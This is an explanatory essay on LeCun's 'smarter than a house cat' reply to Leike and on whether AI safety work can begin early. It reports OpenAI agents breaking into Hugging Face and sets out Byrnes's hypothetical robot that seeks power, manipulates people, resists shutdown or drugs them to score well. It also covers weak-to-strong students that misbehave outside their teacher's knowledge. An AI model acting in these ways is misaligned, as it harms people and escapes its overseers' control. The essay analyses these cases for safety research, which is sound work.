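# Yann LeCun's "smarter than a house cat" reply to Jan Leike, May 2024

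## What Leike wrote and what LeCun answered

In May 2024, Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, where he co-led the team working on how to control machines smarter than people. He then wrote on X that this work was urgent and that OpenAI was neglecting it. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, replied that nobody had even a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat. He compared treating the problem as urgent to planning for the safety of jet airliners in 1925.

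LeCun spoke with some authority. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who have both since warned about the dangers of AI. After the exchange, Leike moved to Anthropic, which makes Claude (Longterm Wiki, *Jan Leike*), and LeCun moved to AMI Labs, which he founded and which has raised over $1 billion (Brown University, 2026).

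Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Much of the work concerns large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn to predict text and underlie ChatGPT, Claude and similar systems. Developers align them partly by having people compare a model's answers, then training the model toward the answers they prefer. This depends on people being able to tell a good answer from a bad one, which gets harder as the model becomes more capable than the people judging it. OpenAI uses the term "superalignment" for the harder problem of aligning AI much smarter than people.

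### Leike's resignation and his thread

OpenAI gave the same name to a team it set up in July 2023 under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. They gave themselves four years. The plan, which Leike discussed that month in episode 24 of the podcast AXRP (2023), was to build an AI that could do alignment research about as well as a person, establish that it was trustworthy, and use it to solve the rest of the problem. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, a fixed amount that would become a smaller share of the total as the company grew.

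The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike announced their departures on 14 May 2024, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4o. Leike's last day was 16 May, and he explained why he had left in a thread on X on 17 May.

Near the start, in the sentence LeCun responded to, Leike wrote that leaving had been one of the hardest things he had ever done because of the urgent need to work out how to "steer and control AI systems much smarter than us." Most of the rest is about OpenAI. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with its leadership over priorities for some time. He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had at times struggled to get computing power, and that safety culture had taken "a backseat to shiny products."

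Leike also wanted the company to put much more of its effort into preparing for the next generations of models, including work on security, monitoring, robustness against adversarial attack, confidentiality, effects on society, alignment and superalignment. Little of this presupposes a superhuman machine, because a company has to protect its models from theft and watch for misuse even if they never get much smarter.

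Some outside reporting supported Leike's complaint about computing power. *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*, a running log of the events on the forum LessWrong, quotes a TechCrunch report in which someone from the team said that OpenAI had often denied its requests. A single anonymous source is weak evidence, but the account agrees with what Leike said under his own name. The Decoder's *OpenAI's former AI alignment head slams company's lack of safety priorities* concluded that OpenAI had apparently not kept the 20% promise. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) noted that Bloomberg reported on the day of the thread that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold it into broader research.

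Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do. On 18 May he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published a longer answer. They cited the work done to release GPT-4 safely and the company's framework for assessing catastrophic risks, but did not mention the 20%. They accepted that safety requirements might delay future releases and wrote that there was "no proven playbook" for reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most tasks.

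### LeCun's reply

LeCun replied on X in the second half of May. His reply echoes Leike's sentence of 17 May, so it cannot be earlier, and a Wall Street Journal interview from that October, quoted in Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research*, dates the exchange to May. Copies of the reply differ: the one in Decision Management Community's *Yann LeCun* has the whole passage about aircraft but lacks a sentence about OpenAI's staff, while another has that sentence but omits most of the aircraft passage. The text below combines the two.

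LeCun replied that before anyone set about "urgently figuring out" how to control superhuman AI, someone would need "the beginning of a hint of a design" for AI that could outthink a house cat, by which he meant an animal that has a mental model of the physical world, remembers, reasons a little and plans. He was claiming that nobody had even the start of a plan for such a system, which is a stronger claim than that no existing system was as smart as a cat.

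He then turned to Leike and his colleagues. He wrote that their sense of urgency revealed "an extremely distorted view of reality," and that it was no wonder "the more based members of the organization" had tried to marginalise the superalignment group. ("Based" is internet slang, a compliment for people who hold to their views without caring who disapproves.) This is the only part of the reply that touches on Leike's complaint about OpenAI. LeCun accepted that people at the company had sidelined the team, and he sided with those people.

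LeCun did not address the rest of the complaint, including whether OpenAI had broken its promise on computing power and whether it was ready for its own next models. Leike could be right about both even if he was wrong about how close superhuman AI is.

In the longest passage of his reply, LeCun imagined someone in 1925 announcing an urgent need to control aircraft that could carry hundreds of passengers over the oceans at close to the speed of sound. He wrote that it would have been difficult to make such aircraft safe before the turbojet was invented and before anyone had flown the Atlantic non-stop. John Alcock and Arthur Brown had already made that flight in 1919, but his point depends on the turbojet. He added that people now fly halfway around the world on two engines "in complete safety," which he credited to "decades of careful engineering and iterative refinements" rather than a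 "magical recipe for safety."

He expected AI to develop the same way. Systems would need years to become as smart as cats and more years to become as smart as people, "let alone smarter." Developers would spend years deploying them and tuning them for efficiency and safety while making them smarter. He also warned against confusing LLMs' superhuman ability to accumulate and retrieve knowledge with "actual intelligence," which answered in advance the objection that chatbots, unlike cats, can explain tax law.

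LeCun's forecast is hard to score because he put no number on any of these stages, and "years" could mean three or thirty. He was a little more definite in the October interview, where he said the kind of AI Altman was promising could easily take decades.

### Where the cat and the jet came from

LeCun had been using both comparisons for some time. At a Meta press event in Paris in June 2023, he said that asking people about AI safety was like asking them in 1930 about the safety of the turbojet, which did not yet exist. Kahn (2023), who reported the remark in *Meta’s chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers ‘preposterous’*, mentions that LeCun's father was an aeronautical engineer. According to TechSpot, LeCun made the same comparison to the BBC. He gave the year as 1920 in a statement quoted in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, and as 1925 in the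 reply to Leike.

LeCun had already compared AI to cats and jets in a 2023 Financial Times interview, which CoinGeek summarises. He argued that regulating AI at that point would be like regulating jet airlines in the mid-1920s, and that the debate about existential risk was "very premature" without a design that could "rival a cat in terms of learning capabilities." He was arguing against government regulation then, but in his reply to Leike he applied the same argument to research. The two cases differ because a premature law can hinder people building useful things, while premature research mostly wastes the researchers' time.

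By early 2024 the cat had become a regular part of LeCun's case against LLMs. In a February Observer article, excerpted in Climateer Investing's *Meta’s A.I. Chief Yann LeCun Explains Why a House Cat Is Smarter* (2024), he said that a cat can remember, understand the physical world and plan complex actions, and that it reasons much better than the biggest LLMs. His slides for a talk at Harvard on 28 March (LeCun, 2024) listed the house cat with a 17-year-old who learns to drive in 20 hours and a ten-year-old who can clear the dinner table on the first try. He argued that all three do things AI could not.

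LeCun had also objected to the idea behind Leike's team. Nobody can just "solve the AI alignment problem," he wrote on X, "let alone do it in 4 years," any more than engineers can just solve safety for turbojets, cars or rockets. His post to Leike is rude and short, but it summarizes a position he had been arguing for about a year, and it deserves a reasoned answer.

### The argument in three premises

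LeCun's reply contains three separate claims, and someone could accept any one of them while rejecting the others.

The *design premise*, which LeCun states outright, is that there is not yet even a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat. This is a claim about AI in May 2024, and whether it is true depends on what counts as smart and on whether LLMs, or something built on them, turn out to be the design he said was missing.

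Even if LeCun was right about that, it does not follow that safety research should wait. That conclusion depends on the *waiting premise*, that nobody can usefully make a technology safe before its basic design exists. His reply only implies this premise, through the turbojet example. He also wrote, fairly mildly, that making passenger jets safe in 1925 would have been "difficult," and difficult work is often worth starting early. Elsewhere on X he went further. He expected alignment to be manageable, and easier than many people claim, but called the question "mere speculation" until there is a design for human-level AI. So he accepts that there is a problem to solve, but disagrees with Leike about when anyone can start working on it.

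The *refinement premise* is that once a design exists, AI will improve over years, so developers can make it safe step by step, as engineers did with aircraft. LeCun means that safety will improve along with the technology, through testing and use, and that there will be time for this. He does not seem to mean patching unsafe systems after the fact, since in his Harvard slides he calls for systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning."

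LeCun concludes from these premises that Leike's urgency is misplaced. The design and waiting premises together imply that work on controlling superhuman AI would achieve little now, and the refinement premise implies that delaying it does little harm.

The refinement premise is the hardest of the three for LeCun to give up. If the design premise is false and today's systems are already an early version of what Leike was worried about, then there is something to work on and the waiting premise no longer gives a reason to hold off, but LeCun could still say that gradual refinement will take care of safety. If the waiting premise is false, useful research can start before the design arrives, though it might not be urgent. Without the refinement premise, however, the other two would mean that nobody can prepare in advance and that there may be no time to learn afterwards, which is a more alarming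 position than Leike's.

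## Is there no design smarter than a house cat?

Whether LeCun's first premise is true depends on what he means by smart. In March 2024, two months before his reply to Leike, he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that intelligent beings, including animals, understand the physical world, have persistent memory, reason and plan. He said that LLMs could do none of these, or only "in a very primitive way." In February, he had credited the house cat with all four abilities. The LessWrong post *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun* collects the main passages from the March interview.

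### What LeCun thinks a cat has

The argument depends mostly on the first ability. LeCun thinks an intelligent system needs a world model, an internal model that takes the current state of the world and an action the system might take, and predicts the state that would follow. The model can ignore most details as long as it keeps the ones that matter for the decision. To plan, the system tries out sequences of actions in the model and picks the one with the best predicted outcome.

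People plan at several levels at once. LeCun's usual example is a trip from his office in New York to Paris. He has to get to the airport and catch a plane. Getting to the airport involves hailing a taxi, which eventually breaks down into steps as small as standing up from a chair. Nobody could plan the whole journey as muscle movements, partly because nobody knows in advance how long the taxi will take. He told Fridman that no one knew how to train an AI system to find these levels for itself.

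LeCun does not think LLMs are simply too small. In the Observer article that Climateer Investing reposted, he said a cat has about 800 million neurons with some 2,000 connections each. That makes 1.6 trillion connections, about as many as the largest LLMs of the time had parameters, the adjustable numbers that do a similar job in a neural network. If a network of that size is still less smart than a cat, the cause must be how it works or what it learns from.

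LeCun says people overrate LLMs because they mistake stored knowledge for intelligence. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he said there that systems that manipulate language "fool us into thinking they are smart." In *AI for the Real World*, a 2026 interview by an investor in his company, he defined intelligence as the ability "to solve new problems you’ve not been trained to solve." On this view, a chatbot that does better on exams each year may only be getting more familiar with the kinds of questions people ask.

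LeCun also has a calculation meant to show that training on text alone can never produce human-level intelligence. He repeated it in an interview covered by Sina's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) on 30 November. Developers train a large model on 20 to 30 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words), or roughly 100 terabytes at three bytes each. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second to the brain, which also makes roughly 100 terabytes. So a small child has taken in about as much data by eye as the model gets from nearly all the public text on the internet.

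When LeCun gave Fridman this calculation in 2024, the child had received fifty times as much data as the text contained. He has since cut his figure for the optic nerves to a tenth, matching an estimate the LessWrong post offered as a correction, and raised his figure for the text fivefold. Counting bytes does not settle much, because most of what reaches the eye repeats what reached it a moment earlier, and children born blind grow up intelligent without visual data, although LeCun says that touch carries a similar amount. The calculation gives some reason to doubt that text alone can produce human-level AI, but developers also train models on images and on problems where a computer can check the answer.

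### Do small errors ruin long answers?

LeCun has a more mathematical argument about how LLMs write. An LLM produces its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. If every token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, and nothing can bring it back, then an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n.

If e = 0.01, a 100-token answer, which is a short paragraph, is right 37% of the time, and a 1,000-token answer is right about 0.004% of the time. LeCun wrote on X that training can make e smaller but cannot eliminate the problem. To get 1,000 tokens right at least half the time, a model would need to go wrong on fewer than one token in 1,400.

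The formula assumes that errors are independent of each other, which LeCun himself told Fridman was "a very strong assumption." Suppose a model still gets 1% of its tokens wrong on average, but all the errors fall in one answer out of ten, on subjects it knows little about. Then nine answers in ten have no errors, however long they are.

The formula also assumes that a model cannot recover from a mistake. This was more plausible in 2023, when a user had ChatGPT play chess and it made nonsensical moves. When the user asked whether there was an error, ChatGPT could not find it until the user pointed it out. But in the same year, researchers had GPT-4 review its failed attempts at a set of programming problems and try again, and its score rose from 67% to 88%.

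Results on longer tasks are even stronger evidence against the argument. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR estimated that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach 27 hours on a harder set of tasks.

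Nobody works for 27 hours without making mistakes, so a model that finishes a task of that length must be catching enough of its own mistakes to succeed. METR's tasks are largely software, and the 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers, where mistakes are easier to catch than in a kitchen. Still, the simple version of the compounding argument is wrong about current systems.

LeCun has a better version of the argument that does not need the formula. He thinks reasoning is a search through possible outcomes, and that LLMs have no world model to search. He calls having a model write out its reasoning before answering "a very, very inefficient way" of getting it to approach reasoning. He may be right, but inefficiency only makes reasoning expensive, and AI companies have been willing to pay for it.

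### More than one scale

Someone can accept everything LeCun says about cats and still doubt that it matters. In October 2024, LeCun told Christopher Mims of the Wall Street Journal that AI models were far from rivalling the intelligence of pets. Mind Matters excerpted the interview in *AI is dumber than a cat?*. In *AI is “dumber than a cat”*, Leiter asked the readers of his philosophy blog what they thought.

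Justin Fisher called the comparison between cats and LLMs "laughably out of place" because they do completely different things. He wrote that Google Maps does something closer to what a cat does, and that the cat has advantages over very short distances but Google Maps does better from New York to Los Angeles. Siddharth Muthukrishnan suggested talking about capabilities instead of intelligence. ChatGPT can translate and write code, while a cat can stalk a bird and land on its feet, using far less energy and training data.

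Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argued that GPT-4o was probably smarter than a cat, because it was probably smarter than he was and he was smarter than a cat. This argument works only if all three can be ranked on a single scale, but LeCun's claim also depends on such a scale.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin sided with LeCun and wrote that LLMs "are not intelligent at all." He still worried that people who believe these systems are intelligent might put them in charge of important things, where they could fail in unforeseen ways. Another commenter thought the cat was the more general agent because it has its own drives, while an LLM does nothing until someone prompts it. That description fits the chatbots of 2024 better than an agent that can work through a 27-hour task.

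LeCun accepts much of this. In a post on X, he endorsed several points by the AI researcher Julian Togelius, including that all intelligence is specialised and that a very dumb but specialised thing can kill a smarter one, as a virus can kill a person. He was arguing that intelligence alone does not make something able or inclined to take over. But if a virus can kill without any intelligence, an AI system is not safe just because it is less smart than a cat.

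*Knowledge is Cheap. Intelligence isn't*, an essay on LeCun's view, describes a cat that looks from the couch to a bookshelf and plans a jump. It notices that the paperbacks on the shelf might shift and finds another way up. The cat has predicted the result of an action and changed its plan before making the mistake, which is what LeCun wants from a world model.

The other case is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released it on 20 November 2026. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) that he found it with Claude. Alpöge guided the approach, but he said that Claude "far outpaced" him towards the end, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). The proof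 is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Lean's community certified it the next day.

Claude could not have retrieved this proof from memory, because nobody had one. LeCun's own test of intelligence is solving a new problem, and it is hard to think of a clearer example, although Claude had a mathematician's help. The proof also shows why correction matters. Even at one token per line, LeCun's formula would require an error rate below one in 25 million for an even chance of getting the whole proof right. With Lean, a model can go back and try again whenever the checker rejects a step.

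The cat can make a jump that Claude cannot, but it cannot follow a line of the proof. Asking which is smarter does not help much with Leike's problem, which is what makes a system hard to control. Most of the relevant skills are more like following a proof than jumping, since a system needs no body to find a hole in a company's software or write a persuasive message. OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, although *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) quotes LeCun blaming the hack on badly designed containment.

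Physical skill does matter for the most extreme scenarios. An AI system that cannot repair a power station needs people who can, and it has a reason to keep them around as long as it needs them.

### Where the evidence favours LeCun

AI is still much weaker at dealing with the physical world than with symbols. In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, built from questions that some model had already got wrong. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to be right consistently, over repeated attempts and slight variations. Mistakes in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with visual perception than with text.

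This is roughly what LeCun would predict. If the models' main problem were reasoning, more reasoning should have helped. But the scores also count against his stronger statements. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* reports that at a Paris conference in July 2026 he called LLMs "completely useless, essentially" for real signals such as video or industrial sensor output. Models that answer at least 96% of such questions correctly are not useless at seeing, though answering a question about a picture is easier than acting in the room it shows.

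Robots give LeCun better evidence. That same month he told the BBC that no robot understands the physical world as well as a rat, a lower bar than a cat. *الذكاء الاصطناعي 'ليس ذكياً' ، فما هو التالي في الذكاء الاصطناعي؟* (الكرمي, 2026) carries the interview in Arabic. In Seoul on 12 October, he said that no robot could yet do what a ten-year-old can do without training. *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (Nam, 2026) also quotes him as saying that there are no "level five" cars, which could drive themselves anywhere. Companies such as Waymo run taxis without drivers, but only in certain areas.

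*AI for the Real World* explains why household robots are hard to build. The usual method is to train a model that turns what a robot sees directly into movements. The best training data comes from people operating robots by remote control, so the supply depends on how many robots and skilled operators a company has. A model trained on one robot arm also typically needs a lot of adaptation before it can control another. Developers are trying to get around these limits with video and with recordings from people who wear sensors while doing chores. One company, Generalist, has trained on about 500,000 hours of physical activity.

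### The alternative at AMI Labs

LeCun told Mark Zuckerberg in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta after 12 years. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) describes his new company, AMI Labs, as a bet against the rest of the industry. It is building world models for factories, robots, wearable devices and healthcare, using what LeCun calls the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). He spent about ten years trying to get models to predict video pixel by pixel, and failed because most of the detail is unpredictable. If someone lets go of a pen balanced upright on their hand, anyone can predict that it will fall, but not in which direction. A JEPA model therefore turns its input into a simplified description that leaves out the unpredictable details, and makes its predictions about that description.

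The published results are modest so far. On 29 October 2026 LeCun and Randall Balestriero posted a study in which, according to Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*, a small model forms a better picture of the world than an LLM 660 times its size. That supports LeCun's view that size is not the main problem, but a good picture of the world is only the first of the four abilities he lists. Earlier that month Quentin Garrido, a researcher at AMI Labs, proposed combining a world model, which predicts the results of actions, with a faster model that chooses a robot's movements. 김 (2026), in *얀 르쿤의 AMI랩스, 로봇에 '미래 예측 능력' 심는다*, reports that Garrido cited research in which robots succeeded at 70% of their tasks, which is still far short of LeCun's ten-year-old.

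### Has the claim narrowed?

LeCun's position on reasoning has changed. In February 2024 he said that LLMs "can’t really invent anything, at least today." The following month he told Fridman that they could not really reason and certainly could not plan. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that current AI only replays the knowledge people have accumulated, except in mathematics and software development, according to 박 (2026) in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He also acknowledged there that AI can prove theorems, according to Jo (2026) in *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world*.

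LeCun explains the exception in *AI for the Real World*, where he says that manipulating symbols is the "substrate of reasoning" in mathematics and programming, so a system that only handles symbols can still do well. He can also cite Moravec's paradox, which he had described to Fridman, the observation that computers can easily play chess and solve integrals but struggle with things every child can do. On that view, a theorem prover is a more capable version of a chess computer. The comparison is a bit strained, though, because chess computers only play chess, whereas Claude also writes software and explains tax law.

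The exception is also larger than it sounds, because AI research is mostly mathematics and programming, and computer security is mostly software. Leike's team at OpenAI had planned to build an AI that could do alignment research, and a common fear about superhuman AI is that AI systems will speed up their own development. Neither requires physical skills like clearing a table.

LeCun has not changed his position on the physical world, and so far he has not needed to. He has also made a forecast that people can check in October 2030. Asia Business Daily's *Professor Yann LeCun* reports that he said in Seoul in October 2025 that existing LLMs would be obsolete within five years.

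But LeCun's premise was that nobody had even the beginning of a hint of a design. That was already odd in May 2024, since he had published his own design in 2022, for a system with a world model, memory and the ability to plan. He could fairly reply that important parts were missing, including a way to learn planning at several levels, but he has since raised over $1 billion to build systems along those lines. If LLMs are a path to AI smarter than people, the design existed when he wrote to Leike. If they are a dead end and he is right about world models, his 2022 design was at least a hint of one.

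## Can safety work begin before the design exists?

Even if LeCun was right in May 2024 that nobody had a hint of a design for a system smarter than a cat, Leike's team could still have been doing useful work. To conclude otherwise, LeCun must also assume that nobody can usefully work on making a technology safe before its basic design exists.

### The case for waiting

How a machine fails depends on how it works, so researchers who don't know the design have to guess at the failures and may spend years preventing ones that never occur. LeCun told TIME that it takes little skill to imagine hundreds of ways for a turbojet to blow up, but that designing a reliable one "requires real talent and real expertise." If the same is true of AI, writing about disasters is the easy part, and the harder work of preventing them can't start until there is a design. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* quotes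 him as saying that without a "semi credible design" everyone was "discussing the sex of angels," an old expression for a pointless debate.

Some early safety research fits this description. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, spent much of the 2010s studying the mathematics of idealised reasoners, including how such a reasoner could trust a successor smarter than itself. LLMs are very different from those reasoners, and developers draw little on that work to align them. In 2024 the institute turned mainly to policy and public communication.

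Other early work proved much more useful. In June 2017, Leike and five co-authors published a way to train an AI system from human comparisons. People watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and picked the clip in each pair that looked more like a backflip. After about 900 comparisons, the robot had learned to do a backflip. OpenAI had not yet built its first GPT model. It later applied the method to language models, and ChatGPT depends on it.

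The method lasted because it depends on so few details of the design. The system has to learn from feedback, and people have to be able to tell which of two results is better. The institute's mathematics, by contrast, relied on a guess about how an AI system would reason. Early safety work may therefore prove useless, but that is less likely when researchers assume less about the machine.

### What engineers knew in 1925

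LeCun's example wrongly places 1925 before the first non-stop Atlantic crossing, which Alcock and Brown made in 1919. He may have been thinking of Charles Lindbergh's solo flight in 1927. The error hardly affects his argument, since Alcock and Brown's flight in a converted bomber would not have taught anyone much about jet airliners.

The date of the turbojet matters more. The French engineer Maxime Guillaume filed a patent for one in 1921. Like later turbojets, his engine would have compressed air, burned fuel in it and used the hot gas to turn a turbine that drove the compressor, while the escaping gas pushed the aircraft forward. Nobody built it, because compressors were not good enough. No turbojet ran until 1937, when Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany each got one working.

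By 1925, "the beginning of a hint of a design" for a jet engine had existed for four years. If a hint is enough for safety work to begin, it could have begun in the year LeCun picked. He could reply that engineers needed a working engine, and for much of the work he would be right, because nobody could find out how turbine blades wear in a jet engine without running one. But by that standard, researchers need a working machine to experiment on, and Leike's team had GPT-4. LeCun would have to go back to his first premise and argue that GPT-4 was the wrong kind of machine.

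Some of the work did not need an engine. By 1921 Alan Arnold Griffith of Britain's Royal Aircraft Establishment had published a theory of why cracks spread. A crack grows when the material around it releases more energy by relaxing than is needed to create the new surfaces. Griffith tested this on glass. Engineers later extended the theory to metals, and it now helps them decide how often to inspect airliners for cracks.

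Griffith was not trying to make jet airliners safe, and LeCun could say that useful safety work happens this way, when someone studies a material they can test. Still, studying cracks would have been a reasonable choice for an engineer in 1925 who did worry about large, fast aircraft. Griffith's record is also a reason to be cautious about expert opinion. In 1926 he published a theory of how to make turbines efficient enough for aircraft, but when Whittle showed him a proposal for a jet engine in 1929, he judged it impractical.

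### A reply on LessWrong

Few people answered LeCun's post directly. The main response that month came from Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI and posted a long account of the departures on LessWrong on 20 May. He quoted LeCun in a section on people who were glad the team had gone, among those who dismissed its concerns as science fiction. He did not discuss LeCun's aircraft comparison, and most of his readers' comments were about the agreements OpenAI had used to stop former employees from criticising it.

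LeCun's reply gave reasons and never used the term "science fiction," so the label is not quite fair. 박 reports that he later used it in Seoul, in October 2026, to describe an AI takeover.

Mowshowitz makes his best argument elsewhere in his post, and not in reply to LeCun. He took Leike's warning about the next generations of models to include GPT-5, and so to mean that OpenAI would have a problem by 2025 at the latest. He did not expect the team's methods to work on a "GPT-9," but he thought they would probably be very useful for GPT-5. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, so the company had a use for the research within 15 months, even if superhuman AI was decades away.

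LeCun's own explanation for why OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, bad containment, supports this. If he is right, OpenAI needed better security before it ran those agents, and security was the first item on Leike's list. LeCun also told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they’ve been asked to do," but that could also describe an alignment failure, because OpenAI did not intend its agents to break into another company, whatever it had literally asked them to do.

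Before 2024, LeCun had suggested that waiting would do little harm. *Transcript and Brief Response to Twitter Conversation* (Mowshowitz, 2023) collected an argument between LeCun and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers on the danger of superhuman AI. In the comments, Mowshowitz quoted LeCun as saying that, at worst, nobody would find a good way to make the systems safe "and we won't deploy them." One reader replied that the disagreement was about how much warning people would get and how reliably a company like Meta would stop. The hack adds another difficulty, because a company can decide not to release a system and still fail to contain it.

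### Weak teachers and strong students

Leike's team had also found a way to study how people will supervise AI that is smarter than they are, though nobody could test this directly in 2023. In December of that year, Collin Burns and colleagues on the team published an experiment in which a small model stood in for the people and a large one for the superhuman AI.

They first trained the small model, the teacher, on correct answers to a task. The teacher then answered new questions, making plenty of mistakes, and the researchers trained the large model, the student, on those answers. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could do with a perfect teacher. They measured how much of the gap the student had closed:

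gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (perfectly taught student − teacher)

If the teacher gets 60% of the questions right and a perfectly taught student would get 90%, a student that learns from this teacher and gets 75% has recovered half the gap. A student that only copied the teacher would recover none of it.

On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 recovered about half the gap when its teacher was a model at the level of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. GPT-4's earlier training had already covered much of what these tasks required, so it could learn the intended task from the teacher's answers without copying every mistake. The researchers then changed the training to reward GPT-4 for keeping its own confident answers when they differed from the teacher's, and it recovered nearly 80% of the gap.

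The results were much worse on the task closest to aligning a chatbot, predicting which of two answers people would prefer. There the student usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. Burns and colleagues also pointed out two ways their setup might be too easy. The human text GPT-4 was trained on may have included examples of people doing the tasks, but such text would have no examples of abilities that no person has. A superhuman model might also be much better at imitating its supervisors' mistakes than GPT-4 was at imitating a small model's.

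Later results have also been mixed. In 2024, researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit AI lab, reproduced the basic effect with small open models, but most of the improvements they tried did not help. The same year, Wenkai Yang and colleagues studied students with two goals that can conflict, such as being helpful and being harmless. Some students behaved well in cases within their teacher's knowledge and badly in cases outside it. The problem got worse as the gap in ability between student and teacher grew, which is a bad sign because people would need the method most when that gap is largest.

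The experiment was still worth doing. The team tested an idea on real models and learned where it fails, which is how LeCun says engineering works. If LLMs are a dead end, the percentages will have little bearing on whatever replaces them. But people will still have to train and correct the replacement, and they will need to know what happens when it is more capable than they are.

### The design LeCun published

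LeCun's 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, describes a system that tries out actions in a world model before it acts. To choose between them, it has to know which outcomes are good. The paper gives it a cost, a number that it tries to keep low over the long run:

cost of a situation = intrinsic cost + the critic's estimate

The intrinsic cost works like an innate drive. Engineers set it in advance, and the system cannot change it. The critic is a neural network that learns from experience to predict future intrinsic cost. Touching a hot stove gives a robot a high intrinsic cost, so its critic should already be giving a high estimate as the robot reaches for the stove.

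LeCun suggested building in something like pain, hunger (a low battery) and curiosity. He also suggested social drives that would make the system find human company and praise rewarding and human pain unpleasant. He wanted engineers to make the intrinsic cost unchangeable so that the system could not drift towards bad behaviour.

Steven Byrnes (2023), who works full time on aligning brain-like AI, examined this part of the design in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. His first example was hunger, which for a robot means wanting to keep its battery charged. If the robot realises that people may not always recharge it, it has a reason to sweet-talk them, or to get control of a charger so that it never has to ask. Alignment researchers call this instrumental convergence: whatever a system's goal, it will usually do better if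 it keeps running and gains resources and power.

Removing hunger does not solve the problem, because a system that only wants to design a better solar cell has the same reasons to avoid being switched off. LeCun has said that AI systems would want to dominate people only if someone designed them to, but Byrnes's robot would seek power even though its designers gave it only a battery and a reason to care about the battery.

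Only the social drives are left to keep the system friendly, and the paper describes them in a few phrases, so Byrnes had to guess how engineers would build them. In his version, people watch video from the robot's cameras and score each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether anyone nearby is happy or in pain. A neural network learns to predict the scores, and engineers then freeze the network and make it part of the intrinsic cost.

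Byrnes imagines a system like this strapping people into beds and putting them on heroin drips. The people are delirious and feel no pain, and they keep thanking the system, so it could get a perfect score on every question.

The people who scored the video never saw anything like this, so the network has to extrapolate. So does the critic, because these plans are unlike any the system has tried. Any neural network can be wrong about unfamiliar cases, but this system searches for the plan that looks best, and a plan can look best because of an error in the network or the critic.

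Considering more plans makes this worse, because the system becomes more likely to act on a serious mistake. Suppose all the plans are equally good and the critic's errors follow a bell curve. The plan that looks best is then the one the critic overrates most. On average, the critic overrates it by about 2.5 standard deviations if there are 100 plans, and by almost five if there are a million.

One reader objected that in LeCun's design the intrinsic cost depends on the system's own description of the world, not on raw video. Byrnes replied that this might help the network with unfamiliar scenes, but people would then have to score internal states they may not understand. He was also unsure how a fixed intrinsic cost could keep working as the system learned and changed its descriptions.

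LeCun thinks this kind of design will make AI safe. Developers fine-tune LLMs to behave well, but users often find ways around that training. LeCun's system would check each plan against built-in objectives and guardrails before acting, and reject any that it predicted would break them. In the title of an October 2024 talk at Columbia, he promised systems that are "steerable and safe," as Currin (2024) reports in *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs Will Match and Exceed Human-Level Intelligence*. Two years later in Seoul, according to the Chinese financial site JRJ, he said that better system architecture and safety engineering could control the risks from AI agents.

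This is a good answer for dangers that a sensor can measure. Engineers can limit how fast a robot's arm moves when someone is close, and a planner that has to stay within that limit is probably safer than a chatbot trained to be careful. Byrnes also sees some advantage in knowing which part of a system holds its goals. But no sensor measures whether people are well, so a guardrail against harming them depends on how accurately the system represents harm, and LeCun has not said how to make that representation accurate.

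LeCun could fairly reply that the paper is a sketch and treats everything else briefly too. Byrnes expected this reply and compared the project to breeding a new intelligent species. He argued that whether the species will care about people can't be left as a detail to fill in later, because researchers might learn to make it intelligent long before they learn to make it kind.

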